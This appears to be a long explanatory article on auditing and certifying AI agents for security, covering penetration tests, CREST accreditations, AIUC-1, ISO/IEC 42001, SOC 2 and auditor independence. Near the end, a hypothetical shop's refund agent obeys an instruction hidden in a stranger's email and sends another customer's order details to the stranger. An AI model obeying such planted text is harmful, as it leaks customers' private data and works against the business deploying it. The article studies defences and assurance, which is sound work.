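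Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity's blog post and research paper for the changes. It also recommends that companies model threats from the start, separate outside content from instructions, attack their own systems regularly, limit agents' permissions, and validate and monitor what agents read.

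Trail of Bits' account doesn't state how many days the work took, and it leaves out severity ratings, success rates and retest results, so the public can't tell whether all five attacks failed after the repairs. Perplexity probably received some of this information, because Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security* lists severity ratings and a retest of repairs as standard for the company's AI work. Trail of Bits calls the work an audit, but its account names no requirements that Comet had to meet, so the work is closer to a penetration test under ISO/IEC's definitions.

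Trail of Bits is unusually open about its assessments of other software. Its *Application Security* lists 98 public assessments that took 551 person-weeks, and gives the effort for all but one. Its list of public AI assessments has two entries, both from 2023, which cover an image-recognition model and a file format for storing models. Who pays may explain part of the difference. Funds that support open-source software sponsored much of the firm's work on open-source projects, whereas a vendor that pays for a test of its own commercial agent has less reason to publish the result.

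### What confidentiality costs buyers

AppSec Labs' *Sample report* is 132 pages long and contains 32 findings about a fictional customer. The firm invented the customer because a real report belongs to the client. Keeping real reports secret makes sense because an attacker could use a list of unrepaired weaknesses to plan an attack. Trail of Bits expects similar products to face similar attacks, so publishing an attack on one agent may also endanger others.

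Buyers often get only a summary. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025) covers Agentforce, the company's platform for business agents. It describes the tests and their scope but "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings". It refers readers to the SOC 2 report for an outside view of how the company resolves weaknesses.

A buyer can learn from such a summary that a test took place, but not whether anyone hijacked the agent. A vendor with ten unresolved serious findings could publish the same text as a vendor with none, so a good result brings little commercial reward. Buyers who want to know more must negotiate for the full report or pay for their own test. Secrecy also extends to flaws that outsiders report. Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic,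 Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Customers who never hear of a flaw have no reason to check their logs for signs that someone exploited it.

Vendors could disclose much more without helping attackers. They could publish the tested configuration, the number of testing days, the findings at each severity level, the attack success rates and the retest results without revealing the text of any attack. Buyers could then use this information to compare products.

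### Testers' own use of AI

Penetration testers now use AI, so a client may have to set rules for the tester's agent as well as its own. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a November study by CREST of threat-led testing, the kind that CBEST governs. CREST surveyed 26 providers and held two roundtables, focusing on financial services.

Most of the providers (81%) use AI beyond experiments, most often for reporting and assessment, and 65% expect it to support at least 40% of their threat-led testing tasks within a year. They are much more cautious about letting it act alone. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question allows AI to run tests autonomously, though one commercial provider does. Explicit client approval is needed to send client information to an outside AI service, 92% say, and 62% say the same about autonomous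 testing.

The 81% figure represents 21 of the 26 firms surveyed, so one different answer would change it by almost four percentage points. The firms also reported on their own practice. Of those that use AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% report better accuracy and realism, but they are judging a service they sell. The general direction is more certain than the exact figures, since Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* cites other CREST research in which 69% of penetration testing providers used AI. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* found that 47% of organisations use AI for reporting.

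The shop's main concern is its customers' data. A tester who pastes the agent's logs into an outside AI service may send it customers' names and addresses, so the rules of engagement should state which services the tester may use and what data those services may receive. The rules should also state which actions need a person's approval. Pogorelec notes that waiting for approval can slow a simulated attack and affect the assessment of the client's response. Security staff who stop a slowed attack in time might not stop a real one. CREST recommends that testers document such changes and consider how they affect the conclusions.

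## Who the auditors are and how they qualify

Nobody needs a licence to sell security audits of AI agents. Some schemes choose their auditors. For example, only a firm that AIUC has accredited can assess an agent for an AIUC-1 certificate. But any consultancy could test the shop's refund agent and call the result an audit. The shop has to judge the consultancy's competence itself, and most of the credentials that can help it do so date from 2025 and 2026.

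### What would make agent auditing a profession

A profession differs from a service that anyone may sell because it has tested competence, entry rules, a code of conduct and discipline. Dentists, for example, must pass examinations and register before they may treat anyone, and their regulator can strike them off for breaking their code. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use a looser definition that includes training, membership bodies, standardised practices and sometimes a legally protected title. They interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, the wider business of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy.

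Agent auditing falls short on examinations, entry rules, codes of conduct and discipline. Auditors don't have to take the examinations that exist, and entry rules apply only within schemes such as AIUC's. An accountant who audits an agent must still follow the accountancy profession's code, while a specialist tester may have no code beyond the contract. Discipline is the weakest of the four. An accountancy body can expel a member for careless work, but a tester who belongs to no such body risks only a lawsuit and a bad reputation. Because most test reports stay secret, careless work may not even harm the tester's reputation.

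Groves and colleagues' interviewees agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each. In the shop's case, an auditor needs technical knowledge to notice that no code enforces the refund limit, legal knowledge to say which customer data the agent may disclose, and risk management experience to judge whether a possible loss of $5,000 a day is serious for this business. Few people are good at all three, so a thorough audit usually needs a team.

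### Four kinds of firm

Most of the firms that audit against AIUC-1 come from accounting and compliance. Sensiba, one of them, lists the others as Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. When Sensiba announced its accreditation, it was still provisional, pending a witness audit, in which an assessor watches the firm carry out a real audit.

Accounting firms know how to trace a requirement to a record, choose a sample and document a conclusion so that another auditor can check it. They also have existing standards to work from. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, quotes its head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah. She believes that ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, can apply to AI, but says that whether it is sufficient is open to debate. Her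 doubt is reasonable, because a general standard can require an auditor to gather enough evidence but can't specify how many injection attempts are enough. Many accountants also lack the skill to attack an agent, so they can confirm that a vendor ran its quarterly tests but can't tell whether the tests were any good. This matters less under AIUC-1, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

Certification bodies issue certificates against published standards, and a national accreditation body checks their work. Their strength is consistency, which ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to secure among those that certify AI management systems. However, a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI, and the certifier may issue one without testing whether any agent can be misled. Some certification bodies also sell technical tests. The British Standards Institution (BSI) offers a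 service that examines algorithms, models and datasets, and uses an international standard on measuring bias. This service could help the shop find out whether its agent treats some groups of customers unfairly, but a review of the agent's permissions needs other evidence.

Penetration testers are good at breaking into systems and find the ordinary faults that SRLabs identified as the easiest route into many AI deployments. But Compare the Cloud notes that a conventional tester may never have dealt with prompt injection or attacks on the documents an agent retrieves. Testers' reports also tend to cover what they broke and omit much of the other evidence an audit needs.

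Specialist AI testers include Gray Swan, Mindgard and Advai, a British company founded in 2020. They see many models fail and keep up with new attacks, so they are probably the best choice for a difficult prompt injection test. However, they have a shorter record than the other firms, and a team focused on the model's behaviour could overlook a database account with too many permissions.

Some firms fit more than one of these categories. Sensiba sells SOC 2 reports, ISO certification and penetration tests as well as agent audits, so the buyer has to ask which of its staff will do the work. A vendor that sells to banks can afford both a compliance auditor and a specialist tester. A small shop that can pay for only one firm should probably agree on the criteria beforehand and choose a penetration tester with experience of agents, who can check the refund limit and the account's permissions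 as well as attack the agent.

Whether an audit counts as "third-party" depends on the definition the buyer uses. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and call a paid outside auditor second-party. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a firm paid by the vendor can still be a third party. Buyers who read documents that use different definitions could easily overestimate how independent the auditor is from the vendor.

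### CREST's two accreditations

CREST opened two AI accreditations for security-testing companies in the summer of 2026. AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, launched on 28 July, covers how a testing firm uses AI in its own work. Security Testing of AI, which followed in August, covers a firm's ability to test its clients' AI systems, so it is the one to look for when choosing an auditor for an agent.

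| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the firm use AI responsibly when it tests? | Can the firm test a client's AI system? |
| Link to CREST's penetration testing accreditation | An optional module within it | The firm must hold it or apply for it at the same time |
| First accredited firms | Ten, by 3 September 2026 | Four, by 11 November 2026 |

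The July accreditation has two parts, which Simpson (2026) describes in CREST's announcement: new company-wide requirements on governance, oversight and transparency, and an annex to the penetration testing standard. More than 50 members had already started the process. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists Packetlabs among the first ten firms. Packetlabs had earlier tested HubSpot's Breeze agents. It may be very good at testing agents, but the accreditation is only evidence that it has rules on matters such as what its staff may paste into a chatbot.

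For Security Testing of AI, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, testing methods, governance and quality controls, and tools. It also looks at how the firm evaluates risks specific to AI and what evidence it requires for its conclusions. Compare the Cloud describes the standard as covering the whole system around the model, including prompts, retrieved data, memory, tools, the software that coordinates them, and any downstream system that the AI's output influences. Firms also need a penetration testing accreditation, so a specialist AI tester has to show competence in conventional work, which should help it spot ordinary faults.

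*Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) reported on 11 November that the first four firms are Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the United Kingdom; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore. None of them was among the first ten under the July scheme. Salivio points out that accrediting a tester doesn't make the systems it tests secure, because their security still depends on the quality of the assessment and on whether the client fixes the problems it finds.

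CREST created the scheme partly because its members said clients were asking about their AI testing credentials. Those members want an accreditation that clients respect, which is a reason to set a high standard, but each also wants to pass. Salivio doesn't report how many firms applied or failed, so outsiders can't yet tell how selective the scheme is. CREST accredits the company, and the company chooses which testers to send, so a buyer should still ask for the testers' names and which agents they have tested before. If CREST withdrew a firm's accreditation, the firm could still sell the same tests.

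### Examinations for individuals

A firm's accreditation doesn't show who will carry out the audit, so a buyer might look at individual auditors' qualifications. Current examinations differ mainly in whether candidates answer questions about AI systems or do practical work on them.

| Qualification | What the candidate does | Practical? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), from ISACA | Answers questions on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | No |
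| AI Red Teamer (OSAI+), from OffSec | Attacks a simulated company network that includes AI systems, then writes a report | Yes |
| AI Platform Security (GAIPS), from GIAC | Shows the ability to audit and secure generative AI applications | Yes |
| Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA), from GIAC | Uses AI to find flaws and imitate attackers | Yes, but as a user of AI |

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, designed the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential for people who already know how to audit. At first it was open only to certified information systems auditors, certified internal auditors and certified public accountants, but in July 2025 ISACA began accepting six more credentials. The examination has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to the AAIA course page of Digicomp, a training company. The operations part covers threats, vulnerabilities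 and change management, all of which matter to an agent audit. A holder should know to ask whether the vendor retested its agent after a model update, but the examination doesn't require candidates to do such a retest themselves. ISACA offers security managers a separate credential, Advanced in AI Security Management.

OffSec, which trains penetration testers, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its candidates have 24 hours, under supervision, to break into a simulated company network, and another 24 to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every step. *AI-300*, OffSec's page for the accompanying course, lists agents among the systems that candidates attack. Eight machines are worth 100 points in total: 15 for each machine with an AI-focused weakness, 10 for each conventional one, and 5 for the server that manages the network's accounts. So five of the machines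 must have AI-focused weaknesses, worth 75 points together. The pass mark is also 75, so nobody can pass on conventional hacking alone.

OffSec lets candidates use AI throughout the examination and warns that those who don't will probably find it "extremely challenging". This is realistic, because testers use AI at work, but as AI improves, it becomes harder to tell how much of a pass is due to the candidate's own skill. The examination also covers only one part of an audit. Candidates don't have to decide which months of a refund log to sample, or whether a company's evidence supports a conclusion about the whole year.

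GIAC, which certifies security specialists, tests practical skills in virtual machines. Its AI Platform Security certification went on general sale on 28 July 2026 and covers data flows, connections to models and how AI applications are deployed, which is close to what a permission review requires. GIAC's Offensive AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) certification uses the same practical format, with real security tools. Its Offensive AI Analyst certification covers using AI to attack other targets, for example by writing convincing phishing messages. As with CREST's accreditations, "AI" in a certification's title can refer to the tester's tools or to the target.

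An audit team could include one person with an audit qualification and another with a practical security qualification. Neither qualification would prove much experience with agents, because much of the training still happens on the job. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, a practitioner named Miller said "There's no university course for this" and described the learning as self-driven. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modular tracks, so that someone who audits AI in finance can show different expertise from someone who works on social media. A track for agents would fit that design. Groves and colleagues also caution that certification is "not a silver bullet", and their interviewees disagreed about who should provide it.

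### The UK's attempt to build a profession

The British government has made the most explicit plan to turn this work into a profession. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in September 2025, covers AI assurance generally, including checks for bias and legal compliance as well as security. It reports 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 workers in the UK AI assurance market, but third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part of that market.

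DSIT first points to quality, which buyers can't easily judge. Certifications in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. Technical standards were still developing, so it wasn't clear what auditors should hold a system to. Firms struggled to hire people who understood machine learning as well as law and governance. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance companies mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use.

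Auditors also have trouble getting information. Their clients worry about trade secrets, and some don't know what an auditor needs, so they may hand over too little or expose data unnecessarily. DSIT lists what an auditor might ask for:

- the limits on what the system is meant to do
- its inputs and outputs
- the algorithm and the model's parameters
- how the company monitors and changes the system
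- documents on management and governance

The list suits a bank's credit-scoring model better than the shop's refund agent. Someone auditing an agent needs the tool configuration, the permissions and the execution records, but rarely needs the model's parameters, which the vendor probably doesn't have.

To raise audit quality, DSIT considered supporting qualifications for individuals, certificates for particular audit methods, or accreditation for firms. It preferred to start with individuals. Certifying methods would be slow and might standardize practices before experts agree on them. DSIT cites an established scheme for security products in which approval takes six months to a year on average. At that speed, an injection test could be out of date before it was certified. DSIT also thought general accreditation requirements would be hard to write because assurance firms did such varied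 work.

CREST accredited its first testers of AI systems 14 months later, but it chose a much narrower subject and could build on an existing standard for penetration testing. DSIT's objection still applies to a single accreditation for every kind of AI auditor.

The roadmap promised a consortium to develop the profession, a code of ethics, a skills framework, work on access to information, and an £11 million innovation fund. The consortium started in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for IT, for an initial year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Groves works, among the founding members. Neither CREST nor an accountancy body is a founding member, although the consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group. Their absence is surprising because penetration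 testers and accountants already do much of the work and have experience of writing professional rules.

BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium should deliver in its first year, including a skills framework, requirements on access to information, and a voluntary code with a registration process. A public register would let buyers look up auditors. It might also provide mild discipline if the consortium removed auditors who broke the code. But as long as registration is voluntary, an auditor who is removed can keep selling audits.

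Results so far are modest. *One year on* (2026), the trade association techUK's notice for a September meeting, still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework and a professional body among the sector's problems. DSIT had planned to open the innovation fund to applications from spring 2026, yet in September techUK was asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

In January 2026, NPL announced a Centre for AI Measurement to help companies and researchers develop and pilot technical assurance tools. The government put 10.5 million pounds into it (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). If that money came out of the 11 million, little remains for other projects. Better measurement could still help agent auditors a good deal, because testers currently have no common method for producing comparable attack success rates for the same agent.

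Even if all this work succeeds, the shop will learn more about its auditor than about its agent, because DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap. GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a product of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and that government's successor will have to decide whether to extend the consortium beyond June 2027.

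## Certification schemes for AI agents

The certificates that agent vendors show buyers cover different things. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, and a SOC 2 report, which vendors often present as a certificate, covers the controls around a service. AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent and is the only one of the three that requires someone to attack it. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is mainly a public register where providers document their controls and display certificates from other schemes.

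| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's management of AI | A service company's controls | A named agent or product | A provider's cloud and AI controls |
| Attacks on the agent | Not required | Not required | At least every three months | Only behind an AIUC-1 mark |
| Who vouches for the assessor | National accreditation bodies | Licensing boards for accountants | The AIUC-1 scheme itself | Depends on the certificate shown |
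| Validity | Three years, with yearly checks | A stated date or past period | 12 months | Depends on the certificate shown |
| Public output | A certificate with its scope | Usually none, as customers get the report in confidence | A certificate; the vendor decides who sees test results | A registry entry |

### What AIUC-1 contains

AIUC launched its standard in July 2025 and describes it as private. According to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026), a consortium develops the standard with outside contributors including Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud, Cisco and the Alliance itself. Anyone can read the requirements and the history of changes online, whereas ISO sells its standards.

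The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC filed with the Financial Stability Board, has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one shop's data away from another's (A005) |
| Security | 10 | Detect hostile input and raise alerts (B002) |
| Safety | 12 | Block topics outside the agent's job, such as medical advice (C004) |
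| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) |
| Accountability | 15 | Check how the model provider handles data (E006) |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks (F001) |

AIUC lists only six of these requirements as external evaluation of the deployed system. Four mainly concern what the agent says: harmful content, answers outside its remit, invented facts, and other high-risk outputs that the company has defined. The other two, on hostile input (B001) and tool calls (D004), deal directly with security. Most of the remaining 45 are assessed from policies, settings and records. A buyer who wants to know how well an agent resists attack should therefore ask for the B001 and D004 results first.

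Scoping removes requirements that don't apply to an agent, and AIUC also treats at least five of the 51 as optional. Those five cover flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring outputs by risk category, letting users pause or redirect the agent, running a quality management system, and documenting the system. A certified refund agent might therefore have no stop button for the shop's staff. Individual controls can be optional too, such as human approval of sensitive tool calls.

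Most controls state an aim and give examples of how to meet it. This lets the same standard apply to a voice agent and a coding agent, and a small vendor can choose cheaper methods than a bank would. But certificates are hard to compare, since two vendors can satisfy the same control with very different safeguards.

AIUC revises its standard several times a year. An update in the first quarter of 2026 merged two requirements into others, and another release followed in July. Two agents certified a few months apart may therefore have met different requirements, so buyers should ask which release the auditor used. Some references in the standard are also out of date. In B001, for example, AIUC suggests the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks, although its filing cites the March 2025 edition.

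### How a vendor gets the certificate

Under AIUC's current model, accredited outside auditors assess the vendor's controls. AIUC tests the agent, reviews the assessment materials, and then issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), which became the first authorised auditor on 3 February, describes the same division of work.

For the vendor of the refund agent, the process would run roughly as follows, based on Schellman's outline:

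1. The parties define which agent the assessment covers and which requirements apply.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the requirements. It might find that the vendor has no cap on daily refunds.
3. The vendor adds the cap and fills the other gaps, with AIUC's help.
4. AIUC runs its attack scenarios against the agent.
5. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

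Schellman says AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, and Fin says four to ten, depending on how mature the vendor's AI governance is. This short period limits what a first audit can establish. If the vendor adds a refund cap in the third week, the auditor will have at most a few weeks of records for it. The auditor can confirm that the cap exists and that it blocked a test refund, but not that it worked throughout a year. For new controls, a first AIUC-1 audit is therefore closer to a Type 1 SOC 2 report, which covers only design, than to a Type 2 report.

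AIUC repeats its tests every quarter during the certificate's 12 months, but the auditor returns only for the annual reassessment. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

More auditors have joined since February. Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that its provisional accreditation had become full. BSI offers the "operational controls audit", which covers governance, policies and processes (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). "Accredited" means less here than it does for ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC keeps the list of accredited auditors on the standard's own website and, in describing the scheme, mentions no national accreditation body that checks them.

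### Which agents have certificates

Most of the announced certificates belong to companies that sell agents to other businesses. Fieldguide, whose agents assist auditors and advisers, announced its certificate in May (Fieldguide, 2026). BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced its AIUC-1 certification on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026). Both claim to be the first company of their kind to hold a certificate, but that is easy to claim while a scheme is new, and it doesn't help a buyer judge the agent.

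KPMG obtained a certificate in August for aIQ Capture, an agent it built and uses itself (KPMG, 2026). The agent interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material that colleagues can use in client work, CFO Dive reports. It went through more than 900 technical tests, including some for prompt injection. Because KPMG is both vendor and deployer, AIUC could test the configuration that the firm's staff use, whereas a business that adds its own tools to a certified agent uses a different configuration from the one tested.

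Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk.

### The link to insurance

AIUC has offered insurance alongside its standard since its launch (Gallin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*). In March 2026, one of AIUC's founders and a representative of Schellman discussed the scheme on the podcast *GRC Engineer*. According to the episode's summary, tying the standard to insurance through the Lloyd's of London market "changes the incentive structure".

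An ordinary certifier earns its fee whether or not the agent later causes a loss, and risks only its reputation if the certificate is worth little. A company that also insures the agents it certifies has to pay for the losses they cause, so it has a financial reason to find the weak ones and charge more to insure them. It also learns from claims which failures are expensive, and can add requirements that address them.

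How well insurance keeps certification audits strict depends on who bears the losses. If underwriters at Lloyd's pay most claims, they have the strongest reason to want strict audits, and a lenient audit hurts AIUC mainly by damaging its relationship with them. The market is also very new. Until insurers have paid a fair number of claims, nobody can tell from the data whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others, so insurers who offer a discount for certification are partly guessing.

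A certified agent isn't necessarily insured. The July text mentions insurers only as possible outside help in plans for handling failures, and it doesn't require vendors to buy insurance. If the vendor has a policy, the shop should find out whether it covers customers' losses or only the vendor's own, and whether it excludes mistakes in the shop's configuration.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

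ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. ISO (2025) defines such a system as the interacting parts of an organisation that establish policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI. A certifier checks whether a vendor identifies the risks of its AI, makes somebody responsible for them, acts on them and reviews the results. A vendor with 40 agents can obtain the certificate without a detailed assessment of any of them.

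The scheme's main strength is that its certifiers must also follow published rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI presents ISO/IEC 42006 as a way to ensure that clients get accredited auditors who meet a common standard of competence.

Its rules on conflicts of interest are strict. A certifier may not advise a client on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses and, before the audit, establish the scope and check whether the client is ready. During the audit, it may point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. AIUC, by contrast, helps vendors close gaps before it tests their agents.

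ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how much time an audit must take, which makes it harder for certifiers to compete by doing less work. AIUC-1 sets no comparable minimum for its tests. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have liability insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This insurance covers failings in the certification process and expressly excludes product liability, so it isn't meant to compensate a customer who buys a bad agent from a certified vendor.

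National accreditation bodies check the certifiers against these rules. BSI (2026) announced in March that ANAB, the North American body, had accredited it, as had UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands.

A management-system certificate can also contribute to a product certificate. ISO notes that a scheme for certifying AI products could reuse the ISO/IEC 42001 documents to avoid testing the same thing twice. Such a scheme would still need its own product requirements. For an agent, these would have to cover its tools and permissions.

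Schellman, which sells both assessments, suggests that vendors with mature governance start with ISO/IEC 42001 and those with strong technical safeguards start with AIUC-1. This suits vendors, because each starts with the certificate that takes the least extra work. Buyers would often prefer the reverse, because agents from vendors with good policies but untested safeguards most need an attack test.

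### SOC 2 and the STAR Registry

SOC 2 is older than either standard, and many corporate buyers ask for it by default. Licensed independent accountants use its Trust Services Criteria to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The accountant issues a report containing an opinion, not a certificate. For the refund agent's vendor, the report can be good evidence of who has access to stored customer data, how the company approves software changes and whether it follows up on security alerts.

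The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria, and its working group will accept comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). Vendors' reports still follow the old criteria and will for some time, because a Type 2 report covers a past period.

AICPA has partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI agents. Bramwell reports that they call it the first "comprehensive", independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. A buyer who receives this certification should check that it comes with results from recent attack tests as well as an accountant's opinion.

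The Cloud Security Alliance has taken a similar approach with its STAR Registry, where cloud and AI providers publish information about their security and privacy controls. Some entries are based on a provider's own answers to a questionnaire and others on outside audits, so buyers have to check which kind of evidence supports an entry. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and since 30 June 2026 a listed company whose agent has an AIUC-1 certificate can also add AIUC's "AI Agent Trustmark" to its entry.

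In the June announcement, the Alliance relies on AIUC-1 for agents and describes no agent certificate of its own, although it publishes detailed audit guidelines that cover agents' tools and identities. A public register still lets a small shop look up a vendor without signing a confidentiality agreement. But the mark appears on the vendor's entry, so the shop has to check that the certificate covers the agent it is buying.

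AICPA and the Alliance both rely on AIUC-1, so much of the market for agent certificates now depends on one company's tests. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that concentration in a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If AIUC's test scenarios miss a kind of attack, every agent with its certificate may be vulnerable to it.

### What the law requires

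Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the new Illinois law on frontier AI requires an outside audit of every deployed agent. The AI Act comes closer, because it requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. This requirement has been postponed until at least December 2027.

Even then, the Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists. This is first-party work in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. The Act requires an outside assessor, known as a notified body, for some biometric systems and many regulated products. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants would therefore usually assess it internally. The refund agent would probably need no conformity assessment.

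Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028. If the refund agent runs on one of these developers' models, the shop may eventually learn more about the developer's safety practices, but it won't learn whether the vendor gave the agent too many permissions.

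Contracts and regulators' expectations will probably drive most agent audits for the next few years. An AIUC-1 certificate does not establish legal compliance. Under requirement E012, the vendor must document which laws apply and how it plans to comply, and review that record every six months. An auditor can find the record in order without checking whether the vendor obeys each law.

Public standards could eventually give all these schemes common criteria. NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose web page was last updated on 20 April 2026, according to AIUC's July filing. The July requirements of AIUC-1 cite NIST's older classification of attacks but no standard from the initiative. For now, an auditor who wants detailed criteria for a single agent has to use a private standard or write them with the client.

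### A certified vendor whose agent obeys an attacker

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The owner chose the agent's vendor because it had a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report for last year and a current ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In March, a stranger emails the shop a question about delivery times, with an instruction hidden in the text. The agent follows the instruction, looks up another customer's order, and sends the details to the stranger. The owner concludes that the report or the certificate, or both, must have been false.

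Both can be accurate. The accountant examined whether the vendor restricted employees' access to the database, approved changes to its software and responded to alerts. None of these controls failed in March. No employee misused an account, nobody changed the software without approval, and the agent used its own valid credentials to read an order and send an email, both of which it was allowed to do. The opinion also did not apply to March, because it covered last year.

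The ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examined how the vendor manages AI risk. The vendor's risk register might list prompt injection, name the person responsible, describe a filter that stops most attempts, and record that management accepted the remaining risk, all of which a management system is supposed to produce. The filter didn't stop the March attack. The certificate confirmed that the vendor had a process for dealing with the risk, and under that process management had accepted that some attacks would succeed.

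Different facts could change this verdict. If the vendor's system description in the SOC 2 report falsely stated that software limits the agent to the order of the customer it is answering, the accountant should probably have noticed. If the risk register didn't mention prompt injection, the certifier should have questioned the vendor's risk assessment. The owner can check the description in the SOC 2 report, but will need the vendor's cooperation to see the register.

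The owner's mistake was to treat evidence about the vendor as evidence about the agent. In its filing, AIUC makes this distinction between certification, which ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, and an assessment of whether the controls on a particular deployment work. It wants the Board to tell financial institutions that a provider's certificates don't show that a specific use is properly configured. AIUC benefits commercially from this argument, but the March attack illustrates why it is right.

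An AIUC-1 certificate would have made the leak less likely, because testers would have had to attack the agent at least once a quarter. A competent tester would probably have noticed that the email tool accepts any address. Like the other two certificates, though, an AIUC-1 certificate could have been accurate even if the attack succeeded, because AIUC-1 sets no maximum attack success rate. Fieldguide and KPMG held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before they obtained AIUC-1, so they evidently saw a use for both.

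The two documents may still help the shop after the leak. A vendor with working SOC 2 controls should have logs showing which order the agent opened, and one with a working AI management system should have someone responsible for investigating and fixing the cause. At the next surveillance audit, the ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can examine what that person did. If the vendor has done nothing by then, its certificate should be in doubt.

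## Auditor independence

An auditor is independent if nobody with a stake in the conclusion can influence it. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money: an auditor either is free of compromising interests and relationships or is not. That test misses some of the ways an agent audit can go wrong. For the shop's refund agent, the main threats are:

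- The vendor pays the auditor, chooses which one to hire and can switch to another next year.
- The auditor also sells advice and ends up judging repairs that it recommended.
- The organisation that wrote the standard earns money from every certificate.
- The auditor relies on the same AI model as the agent and misses the same attacks.

An audit involves many small judgements, such as whether one successful injection in 300 attempts is a minor finding. An auditor who wants to keep a client can settle each of them in the client's favour without lying.

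### When the audited company pays

The vendor's power to switch auditors probably matters more than the payment. An auditor with a guaranteed five-year contract could fail the refund agent and still get paid, but one that must win the vendor's business each year may lose it to a more lenient rival. SOC 2 auditors already face this pressure. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. He expects the same of AIUC-1, because vendors choose their auditors there too.

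The best evidence on the size of the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

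Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

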